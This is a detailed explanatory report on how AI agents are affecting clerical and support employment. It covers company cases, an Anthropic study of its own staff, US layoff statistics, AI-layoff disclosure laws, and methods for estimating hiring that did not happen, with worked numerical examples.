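IBM was an early public example of a company planning to reduce hiring because of AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs such as human resources. About 26,000 employees did work that did not involve customers, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them, or about 7,800, over five years. By the attrition formula, IBM could make this reduction without layoffs if about 7 percent of those employees left each year and it replaced none of them.

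Two years later Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff, less than 3 percent of the 7,800. He also said IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. IBM's annual reports show its company-wide workforce falling from 288,300 at the end of 2022 to 270,300 at the end of 2024, though he may have meant particular divisions or a shorter period. The reports don't separate back-office staff from the rest, and IBM was also paying for layoffs in those years, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the hiring pause. In February 2026 its human-resources chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, said IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, but she didn't say from what number.

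In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI agent built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time people. Customers settled their problem in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for 2,800 people. Klarna's figure of 700 makes sense if one person handles four text chats at once, which is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Contractors employed most of Klarna's customer service workers, so a cut of 700 people would have mainly reduced Klarna's payments to suppliers and hardly changed its own headcount.

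That headcount also fell, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for Klarna's stock market listing. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said in December 2024 that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that roughly a fifth of its staff left each year. Klarna was still advertising some jobs, mostly to replace engineers who had left. If nobody had joined during those two years, departures at that rate would have left about 3,700 people. Klarna ended up with fewer even though it was still hiring in 2023, so attrition at the usual pace cannot explain the whole drop. People may have left faster once they saw that departing colleagues were not being replaced, and Klarna also sold its online checkout business in 2024.

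In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company started recruiting people for customer service again, on flexible remote shifts. By November 2025 it had restored the option of talking to a person but had not returned to its old staffing. Klarna said then that its agent was doing the work of 853 full-time people and that the company had about 2,900 employees. Many headlines overstated the change by treating it as a retreat from AI.

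### Salesforce and ServiceNow

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in late summer 2025 that he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents meant he needed fewer. Although this sounds like 4,000 layoffs, Salesforce told reporters that its agent had reduced the number of support cases, so it no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer jobs. The company also said it had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work.

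These accounts don't quite add up to 4,000. Salesforce put the agent on its help site in October 2024, less than a year before the podcast. Even if a quarter of support staff left each year, attrition would have removed only about 2,000 people in that time. If the "hundreds" who moved were as many as 900, more than 1,000 are still unaccounted for. Some of them may have left before the agent was introduced, or Benioff may have counted contractors, or Salesforce may have laid them off. The company's annual report gives total staff of 76,453 in January 2025, up from 72,682 a year earlier, but that total also includes new salespeople, so it could hide a change of 4,000 in one department.

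ServiceNow sells software that handles office requests such as password resets and human-resources questions, and it both uses and sells AI agents. According to Neely, its finance chief told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people". A December headline, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026), made a stronger claim. Both may describe reduced hiring, if ServiceNow measures the reduction against its hiring plan.

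ServiceNow's finance chief may well be right about the saving, but investors can't verify it from the company's results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $4.11 billion for the quarter, up 20.5 percent, while the operating margin fell from 17 percent to 9.5 percent because of the cost of acquisitions. If the company had avoided 500 hires at $200,000 a year each, it would have saved $25 million a quarter, or 0.6 percent of revenue, which is too small to detect when the margin fell by 7.5 points.

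Kobie also reports that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, predicts there will soon be 2.5 agents for every human. The number of agents is a poor measure of their effect on jobs, since one agent may settle a thousand tickets a day while another may sort one person's email.

### Two banks

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia declared 45 call-centre jobs redundant after introducing an AI voice system, which it credited with cutting calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union went to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the 45 people choose whether to stay.

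The bank's numbers should have raised doubts. Forty-five people working 40 hours a week supply 1,800 hours. If 2,000 fewer calls freed all of that time, each call would have taken 54 minutes. Call-centre staff spend part of the day waiting, training and on breaks, but even if they were on the phone for only half of it, the average call would have lasted 27 minutes, although the calls a machine can settle are usually short.

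JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, planned a slower change. In May 2025 Marianne Lake, who runs its consumer business, told investors that AI would help cut at least 10 percent of operations staff over five years. These employees do clerical work such as processing statements and handling fraud cases. If they quit at the average rate for finance and insurance, about 16 percent a year, the bank could reach 10 percent by not replacing one in eight of those who quit. A bank could probably shrink its operations staff by 2 percent a year with ordinary software, so it would be hard to attribute the reduction to AI.

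Employers who lay people off and then need them again pay twice, first in severance and then in recruitment. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Replacing workers with AI?* that the research firm Gartner expects employers to have rehired 30 percent of the workers they laid off because of AI by 2029, at a much higher cost. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on workforce planning, but it fits the earlier argument for waiting before a layoff.

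### A measured gain in a call centre

None of these companies has published a comparison with similar workers who did not have the AI. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, includes one. A large American software company gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during text chats and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore it. The economists had records for 5,179 workers, most of them in the Philippines, and compared those who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet.

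Workers with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour. The gain was 34 percent for novice and less skilled workers, and close to zero for the most experienced. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. The economists argue that the assistant spread the best workers' habits to newcomers. After two months with the tool, new staff did as well as people who had worked for more than six months without it.

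With a 14 percent gain, 877 people can solve as many problems as 1,000 did before. The study did not measure whether the company cut staff, and the company had good reasons not to. It could answer customers faster or take on more of them. It could also put new recruits on difficult chats sooner, which makes inexperienced applicants more attractive. The opposite happened to junior programmers in the Copilot study, perhaps because the support workers still had to deal with customers themselves.

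Workers with the assistant were also less likely to quit. The effect was largest among those with under six months' experience, whose departure rate fell by about 10 percentage points from around 25%. The evidence is weaker than for productivity, because the economists could compare a worker's speed before and after the tool arrived but could not do the same for quitting, which a person does only once. If the effect is real, it slows down employers who shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave. An office that wants to go from 1,000 people to 877 this way needs about eight months if a fifth of its staff leave each year. If the tool cuts departures by two-fifths, as it did for the newest workers, the office needs 13 months.

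Call centres usually lose staff quickly and spend a lot on training, so better retention can save a company money without cutting jobs. The savings on recruitment also appear in its accounts. The study covers an assistant built on an early language model. An agent that handles the whole conversation, as Klarna's does, takes the chat out of the queue, so workers can't learn from it.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

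Anthropic has published more about its own workforce than any of the companies above. A study of the company by Wilmers and colleagues, published on 16 October 2026, combines employment records, logs of AI use, output measures, surveys and 17 interviews. Anthropic uses its own agents for nearly everything. It has more than 3,500 employees, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

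The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in mid-2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these are shares. The company tripled in size in a year, and technical hiring kept growing. Technical hiring would have had to triple for the number of junior recruits to stay the same, and Anthropic has not published how much it grew.

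Technical employees fell from 61 to 56 percent of the company as it tripled in size. For every 100 employees at the start, 61 were technical, about 13 of them junior. At the new shares, the tripled company would have 168 technical employees, about 24 of them junior. The number of junior technical staff therefore nearly doubled, but it would have reached 35, or about 11 more, if their share of technical staff had not changed. These figures are only a guide, because the shares may not all cover the same months and promotion also moves people out of the junior grade. But the pattern is the same as in the 50-clerk case.

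Anthropic's managers connect the change to AI. The discussion began in January 2026 in the teams that used Claude most, and by April the engineering and research teams had given junior posts a lower priority. In a survey by Wilmers and colleagues that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to recruit fewer people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that juniors stayed at about a quarter of hires and of staff outside the technical departments. If the famous, fast-growing company had simply become choosier, their share should have fallen in every department. The evidence for an effect of AI is therefore fairly good, though it concerns programmers and researchers at a single, very unusual firm.

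The evidence on clerical work at Anthropic is mixed. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account, describes administrative, finance and human-resources teams that stayed lean with the help of AI agents, automated checks and outsourced support tickets. One administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team had moved on to planning and coordination. Accounts payable staff also processed more invoices each. But Token Runner quotes Anthropic as saying that hiring in sales, finance and recruiting has outpaced technical hiring. A finance department can be lean for its workload and still hire heavily. People at another firm may also be doing the work on the outsourced tickets.

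Outsourcing also artificially raises another of the study's measures, revenue per employee. Anthropic's revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times that of Google in 2003 or Meta in 2009, after adjusting for inflation. AI may explain some of the difference, but so may the price customers will pay for AI models, which doesn't depend on how many clerks the company needs.

The most widely quoted figure is that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. To count agents' hours, the economists added up the running time of sessions that employees had started, including helper agents working in parallel, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. To count employees' hours, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. Fortune's reporter says agents overtook people in March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring*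 (2026), relying on the *Guardian*, says it happened in May. The two dates may come from different counts, since the Chinese account says the March total also includes agents that run without anyone directing them.

Agent hours do not measure labour saved. In the usual conversion to full-time equivalents, six times 3,500 employees would come to 21,000 posts, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have hired that many people otherwise. Agents may spend those hours on work that no one would have paid a person to do, or on work that nobody uses. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

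Output per person did rise, with engineers submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. Agent-written code was deleted or reversed no more often than code the same engineers wrote themselves. The economists also compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who did not, and found that adopters produced much more code afterwards. They acknowledge that the adoption dates were not randomly assigned. An engineer may take up agents and write more code in the same month because a big project has started. The Copilot study used contract reviews to avoid this problem.

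Human attention now limits how much agents can do. In employees' sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Hochstein highlights the study's estimate of how long it would take to read everything the agents write: 12 hours a week for someone in marketing, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The finance figure is the most relevant to clerical work. An accountant who read everything would have no time for anything else, so finance staff must already be skipping much of it or using other software to check it. Where an auditor or regulator requires a person to check each item, agents will eliminate fewer jobs than one would expect from their speed.

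Staff already at Anthropic have mostly changed jobs within the company. A team that wrote short texts for the company's products now leaves that work to AI and writes instructions and tests for Claude instead. Employees with at least a year's service were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Fast growth makes these moves easy, as it did for the offices with computers in the 1950s. Anthropic concedes that its measures do not help applicants: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

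Outside researchers were sceptical. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the *Guardian* that the study read like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no independent auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was then expected to list on the stock market within weeks. He is right about the auditing, because Anthropic released charts and totals but not the data behind them. Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. A finding that agents replace junior staff helps to sell agents, but it also invites regulation, and the economists reported several things that would not help sales, such as the amount of output nobody can read.

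Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to give work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Hochstein agrees, since senior engineers have to start as junior ones. Both are objecting to what Anthropic did, on the assumption that the finding is correct. Morgan Frank, of Case Western Reserve University, said of the labour market in general that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared, and that some bosses credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The early decline in the payroll data supports his first point, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic's account than it might seem, because Anthropic's advertisements for junior technical jobs fell particularly sharply after December 2025, years after that earlier deterioration, and in a company that had tripled in size within a year.

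## Layoff announcements, legal notices and official statistics

Public records of job losses have rules about what they include, whereas executives choose what to tell investors about AI and jobs. The main American records are a monthly count of announced job cuts, the notices that employers must file before a mass layoff, and two government surveys of employers. When these records give a reason for a layoff, it comes from the employer, and nobody verifies it.

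### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It does not count cuts that employers do not announce.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) appeared in October, but its figure covers January to July, when employers attributed about 24 percent of the 477,033 announced cuts to AI. In all of 2025, they had blamed AI for 54,836 cuts. By the end of November, the 2026 total for AI had reached 142,393, or 21 percent of the year's announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

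The monthly figures vary widely. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a record 38,579 for May and 1,265 for October. The November figure was 20,992, while August, September and October together totaled only 8,688. AI's ability to do office work did not decline over the summer, so the swings must mostly reflect when a few large employers made their announcements.

One company's plan probably accounts for most of the job cuts announced by consumer products companies in November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in that sector and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. If Challenger attributed the cuts to AI, the plan also accounts for most of the month's AI figure.

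The plan could be carried out without layoffs. By the attrition formula, a workforce shrinks by 20 to 30 percent in four years if 6 to 9 percent of it leaves each year and the company replaces no one. The Challenger count, which newspapers often report as layoffs, can therefore include gradual reductions made by leaving posts unfilled, but only if the employer announces them as cuts.

Insurers are closer to the clerical case. They announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record, ahead of 5,459 in November 2008. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. But Challenger breaks down cuts by industry and state, so it is unclear how many of the 5,711 were clerical jobs.

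"A factor" is also a loose standard. Challenger's categories do not seem to overlap, since AI's 28 percent of November's cuts and the 33 percent that employers attributed to market and economic conditions add up to 61 percent. If an employer names three causes, Challenger presumably counts all its cuts under one of them.

AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 4.7 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21 percent in the same months of 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI grew by a factor of 2.6, and the rest of the increase in share came from a 41 percent fall in total announced cuts. More than half of that fall was in government, which had announced around 300,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025.

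The ranking of reasons employers give for layoffs also shifts. 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, reports that AI was the reason cited most often in 2026 through September. A month later, market and economic conditions had overtaken it.

### Compared with all layoffs

The national layoff total comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers. The survey has no questions about why employers laid people off or what work those people did.

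JOLTS recorded 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025, or about 19.4 million when scaled to eleven months. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equal 0.7 percent of that scaled total. Even if employers had announced only one in ten AI layoffs, AI would account for about 7 percent of the total.

The comparison is rough, because announced cuts may take years or never happen, while the JOLTS total includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal staff. In the week to 26 September 2026, 197,000 Americans made a new claim for unemployment benefits. That was close to the lowest number since 1969, but still more than the number of job cuts that employers linked to AI in eleven months.

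AI's 21 percent share of announced cuts is not a reliable estimate of its share of all layoffs. Announced cuts of every kind came to 692,510 by the end of November, less than 4 percent of the layoffs in a typical eleven months. The employers that announce cuts also tend to be large, so the announcements leave out cases such as a dentist replacing a receptionist with an AI booking agent.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg also reports a June estimate by the bank that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Some of the difference may be reduced hiring, which the bank's count leaves out. But the 11,000 comes from a model, and employers were announcing well over 5,000 AI-attributed layoffs a month by 2026, so the difference is a poor measure of reduced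 hiring.

### Layoffs that AI did not cause

Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors would usually rather hear about automation than about falling sales or overhiring in 2021. AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work, when employers cut jobs to fund AI spending. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that even where AI does not replace the jobs, it takes "the money for those roles". Goldman estimates that global AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2026.

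A software company that lays off 500 people to help pay for data centres can truthfully give AI as the reason, even though no agent does any of their jobs. An insurer can give the same reason when it cuts staff because an agent now settles claims. The difference matters for forecasting clerical employment, because the software company's cuts should stop when it stops building, while the insurer's may continue as its agents improve.

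The evidence that employers exaggerate AI's role is mostly circumstantial. Technology companies, which are spending heavily on AI and over-recruited during the pandemic, announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry. In the Copilot study, general conditions explained at least half of the slump in technical hiring, so they probably explain some of the layoffs too. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the firm does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) describes a tracker of AI-related unemployment in the state. In California overall, benefit claims by people from highly exposed occupations have not jumped, though claims have risen among some college-educated workers.

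Outsiders seldom get to test an employer's claim that AI replaced workers, so proof in a particular case is rare. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew its claim that an AI voice system had made 45 call-centre jobs redundant, but only after the staff's union took the case to the workplace tribunal.

### Mass-layoff notices and New York's checkbox

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give notice before they close a site or carry out a mass layoff. Employers do not have to state whether AI played a part. Several states have their own versions, and New York's is the first with a question about automation.

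According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), a New York employer must generally file a notice 90 days ahead if, within 30 days, it lays off at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 regardless of their share. Closings, some relocations and some cuts in hours also require notice.

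If the invented claims office laid off 100 of its 1,000 clerks because of an agent, New York would require no notice unless the cut amounted to closing a whole unit, because 100 clerks are only 10 percent of the site and fewer than 250 people. A 60-person office that laid off 25 clerks would have to file a notice.

Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. According to National Law Review (2026), either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and employers are not reporting it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), written in December, also found no notice citing AI in the year after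 the change.

If all 160 companies answered honestly, automation probably played a part at fewer than 2 percent of such companies, because at a rate of 2 percent there would be only about a 4 percent chance that none of the 160 reported it. A rate that low would be believable for AI alone, since most of these notices date from 2025, when employers nationwide blamed AI for under 5 percent of announced cuts, and a few large companies elsewhere could account for those cuts.

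But the box covers every kind of automation, including self-service kiosks and ordinary payroll software, which have been removing jobs for decades. It is hard to believe that none of 160 mass layoffs involved any of them. Some employers must have wrongly left the box blank, either to avoid admitting the cause or because they did not know what the question covered. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that there is no clear guidance on what counts or whether employers have to answer, although Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory.

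Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* cites reputational harm as a reason for silence. Companies readily announce that AI now handles customer service or accounting, but saying that it replaced the people who did that work is riskier. What they say also depends on the audience. Among the technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, more than half of those that had reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls. Admitting on a legal form that AI replaced workers brings no reward, and the admission may be examined in court. In the Hangzhou case, the employer said it dismissed a worker because AI had replaced them, and the court held that this was not a lawful ground.

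New York's count of zero is therefore consistent with both kinds of error. A company that exaggerated AI's role to impress investors would leave the box blank because the truthful answer is no, and a company that replaced clerks with an agent might leave it blank to avoid trouble.

### The Census Bureau's question

The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Goldman's summary of the latest results, 25.0 percent of American establishments use AI and another 28.2 percent expect to within six months. In computing and publishing, the share using it is above 60 percent. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, whereas firms in the New York Fed's surveys made fewer job cuts than they had predicted.

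A rise in the Census figure can also come from a change in the question's wording. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover AI use "in any business function", so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. A yes answer is also weak evidence about jobs, because an insurer would give it whether one manager drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents settle most claims.

Goldman's economists found that payrolls outside manufacturing grew more slowly in the industries that use AI most. The relationship is statistically significant, but the heaviest adopters include software firms, which were already cutting back after the pandemic. The data also cannot separate layoffs from reduced hiring, because both slow payroll growth.

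### What each record would show

In the 100-clerk case, the invented office can lay off 100 people or make 150 hires instead of 250. If it were in New York, announced any layoffs and took part in both surveys, the records would look like this:

| Record | What starts an entry | Who gives the reason | Office lays off 100 clerks | Office avoids 100 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger count | A public announcement | The employer | 100 cuts | Nothing, unless it announces a target |
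| New York WARN notice | A layoff above the threshold, or a closing | The employer, by checkbox | Nothing, because the layoff is too small | Nothing |
| JOLTS | The month's survey form | Nobody | 100 layoffs | 100 fewer hires than otherwise, with nothing to mark them |
| Census business survey | The survey form | Nobody | "Uses AI" | "Uses AI" |

Avoided hires lower the number of hires in JOLTS, but American employers make over five million hires a month, and no one can detect 100 missing hires, or even 100,000, without knowing how many there would otherwise have been. Employers' announced hiring plans, which Challenger also publishes, are even less useful for this. They totaled 678,188 in the first eleven months of 2026, about 1 percent of the hires that employers make in that time, and roughly 72 percent were for seasonal jobs.

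Counting a vacancy that was never posted requires a dated record showing that the post existed or had a budget, that the employer decided not to fill it, and why. Of the 100 avoided hires, 50 would have replaced clerks who left, and each of those clerks has a personnel file and, for a while, an empty line on the staff chart. The other 50 are posts that growth would have added, and they exist only in a hiring plan that the finance department can quickly revise.

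California's legislature considered making employers create such a record. An earlier version of Senate Bill 951 would have required a notice of "technological cessation of hiring". According to a California Legislature analysis, the employer would have had to describe the job functions, the AI system's type and supplier, and the reason for using it. The employer would also have had to state how many other jobs, if any, the change had created.

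However, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the duty applied only when an employer permanently stopped hiring or contracting for a particular occupation or position because of AI or automation. An office that hired 150 clerks instead of 250 would have had nothing to report, because it was still hiring clerks. But the duty would have covered an office that permanently stopped using agency clerks because of an AI agent, a change that normally doesn't appear in the office's own figures.

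### Laws and bills on disclosure

Several American measures would make employers say more about AI and jobs, and most of them extend the rules on mass layoffs.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Covers unfilled posts? | How an employer could comply and reveal little |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN checkbox | In use since March 2025 | No | Leave the box blank |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October | No | Attribute the layoff to a reorganisation |
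| California's SB 951 | Signed on 30 September | Apparently not | Decide that AI was not a substantial cause |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in early September | Yes, as an effect on hiring | Report a small effect in general terms |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Yes | Delete posts before they count as unfilled |

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) summarises SB 951 as signed. The law requires additional disclosures when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but does not change the state's thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties. A California employer with 75 or more staff must give notice if it lays off 50 people within 30 days, whatever share of the site's staff they make up. The invented office would therefore have to report a layoff of 100 clerks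 in California but not in New York. The 60-person office that laid off 25 would have to report it only in New York. In Giella's account, the law addresses hiring only through a study that the state's employment department must carry out, so the duty to report stopped hiring seems to have been removed.

The start date is disputed. KQED gives 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws, while Giella gives July 2027.

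According to the Assembly analysis, a layoff counts if AI caused it "in whole or in substantial part". Focal News' *California's New AI Layoff Disclosure Law Takes Effect Jan. 1* (2026) reports the state Chamber of Commerce's warning that this vague wording will lead to years of litigation. The Chamber has a point, because employers must judge the cause of their own layoffs, which is as hard for them as it is for managers answering surveys. Suppose the office loses a large broker in the spring and lays off 100 clerks in the autumn, when its agent is doing the work of 30. One lawyer could call 30 percent substantial and another could disagree. Fear of a lawsuit might make some employers disclose more, but it could equally lead them to avoid mentioning AI in the documents that explain a layoff.

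New York's proposed AI Labor Information Act would cover firms that have laid nobody off. Businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year on AI's impact on hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The legislature passed the bill in June. Its sponsors were publicly urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and lawmakers were still pressing her on 4 September. How much the reports reveal about hiring would depend on whether the state asks for numbers and what those numbers are compared with.

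U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under the bill, federal agencies and major companies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, the reports would be quarterly and would also cover hires due to AI, retraining, and positions left unfilled because of automation. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version introduced in June 2026, also says it would cover "hiring shifts" as well as layoffs.

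The Clarity Act is one of six bills on AI and the labour market that GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026) counted between March 2025 and March 2026. By August, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Giella still described the Clarity Act as a bill in December.

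The Clarity Act goes furthest towards counting avoided hires, but an employer could easily comply while reporting a low number. Suppose the invented office has to report the positions it left unfilled because of its agent, and the true figure is 100. If managers remove the 50 growth posts from the hiring plan in December, before the agent arrives, the count falls to 50. If they also abolish each post on the day the clerk leaves, the office has no unfilled positions and can report zero without lying. An office that wanted to impress investors could instead report 170 by using the padded hiring plan from the earlier example.

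## How to measure hiring that did not happen

If a manager abolishes each post when a clerk leaves, the office has no unfilled positions to report. But it still ends up with fewer clerks than similar offices without an AI agent, and anyone with staff records from both can estimate the difference.

Public data are not detailed enough to measure hiring that did not happen. Meng and Chen point out that national figures can look the same whether employers freeze hiring, don't replace workers who leave, or let their newest recruits go. They conclude that to tell these apart, researchers need data on recruitment, replacement, contracts and separations, linked to a measure of AI use from before the employer's decision. The timing matters because a hiring shortfall can also lead to AI use. An office that can't find clerks may buy an agent to cover the gap, and a researcher who sees only the agent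 and the low hiring will wrongly conclude that the agent reduced hiring.

### The unit, the date and the records

The best unit to measure is one occupation in one establishment, such as the claims clerks at a single office. Figures for a whole firm are too broad, and Liu and Webber warn for this reason that their totals of job advertisements could miss losses in particular occupations. Clerks move between teams, so a single team is too narrow. The analyst should also settle which jobs count as clerical before the office starts using the agent. Otherwise an office that renames its claims clerks "claims automation specialists" will seem to have stopped hiring clerks.

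The date of adoption is harder to choose. Raymond and Dillon used the first month a firm held any GitHub Copilot licence, which suited a product that firms generally bought for most of their technical staff. But an insurer might sign a contract for a claims agent in January, test it on broken windscreens in June and give it most claims in November, and any of those months could count as the adoption date. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt it without their workers using it. They also found that employment declines were associated with firms' deployment of AI in business functions and their investment in it. After accounting for these, they found no association between employment declines and workers' own use of AI for tasks.

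The two things to record are therefore the month when the agent starts handling real claims and the share of claims it completes each month after that. A survey answer is a poor substitute because, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, measured adoption depends on how the survey asks the question.

Most employers already hold the other records, though seldom in one place.

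| Record for each unit and quarter | Usual source | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hires still employed at quarter's end | Payroll | Counting a trainee who lasts three weeks as a filled post |
| Backfills | Vacancy requests matched to leavers | Confusing an unfilled departure with growth that never came |
| Quits and retirements | Exit records | Reading a fall in quits as a fall in layoffs |
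| Layoffs | Exit records | Missing layoffs that fewer quits conceal |
| Transfers in and out | Personnel system | Counting a clerk who changes office as a lost job |
| Agency and contractor spending | Supplier invoices | Missing workers who were never on the payroll |
| Output, such as claims settled | Claims system | Blaming the agent for a loss of customers |

For each departure, the office should also record the date someone decided whether to refill the post, and the reason. The reason is an opinion, with the same weaknesses as a survey answer. The date is more useful because it shows whether the decision came before or after the agent was introduced.

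### Choosing the comparison

The simplest counterfactual is the hiring plan, but managers can pad it. Hiring at comparable offices that don't yet have the agent is harder to manipulate.

A firm with many offices can randomize the order in which they get the agent, which outside researchers can't do. If the firm can't randomize, it should at least fix the order in advance for reasons unrelated to staffing. Researchers can look for dates that someone else fixed, as the contract reviews did for Copilot. A statistical office could link the records it already has. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* guide describes an internal file with hires, separations, job creation and job destruction for each establishment, and identifiers that link it to the bureau's other business data. Linking this file to the bureau's survey answers on AI would allow comparisons of establishments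 with and without AI, though not of occupations.

Before relying on a comparison between two groups, the analyst should check that they looked alike beforehand. By convention, a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations is acceptable. Raymond and Dillon's early-review and late-review firms met this standard on every characteristic compared except size, where the gap was 0.24 standard deviations.

In a staggered rollout, the comparison group should include only offices still waiting for the agent, as in the Copilot study. Offices that already have it make a bad comparison group because hiring tends to recover after one round of automation. Suppose early offices cut hiring to 4.0 per 100 clerks a quarter and return to 5.2 the next year, just as late offices get the agent and fall from 5.4 to 4.0. Hiring in the late offices fell by 1.4, but measuring it against the early offices adds their recovery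 of 1.2, so the fall looks like 2.6. Common regression methods can make this comparison without the analyst noticing.

### A worked estimate

A hypothetical insurer has 40 claims offices with 100 clerks each. It gives 20 offices an AI agent on 1 January and the other 20 offices later. It then averages each group's hires and separations over the year before and the year after 1 January.

| Invented insurer, per 100 clerks per quarter | Year before | Year after | Change |
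|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, offices with the agent | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Hires, offices without it | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Separations, offices with the agent | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Separations, offices without it | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 |

Subtracting the change in the comparison offices from the change in the adopting offices gives

effect on hires = −2.0 − (−0.6) = −1.4

effect on separations = −0.4 − (−0.3) = −0.1

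effect on headcount = −1.4 − (−0.1) = −1.3

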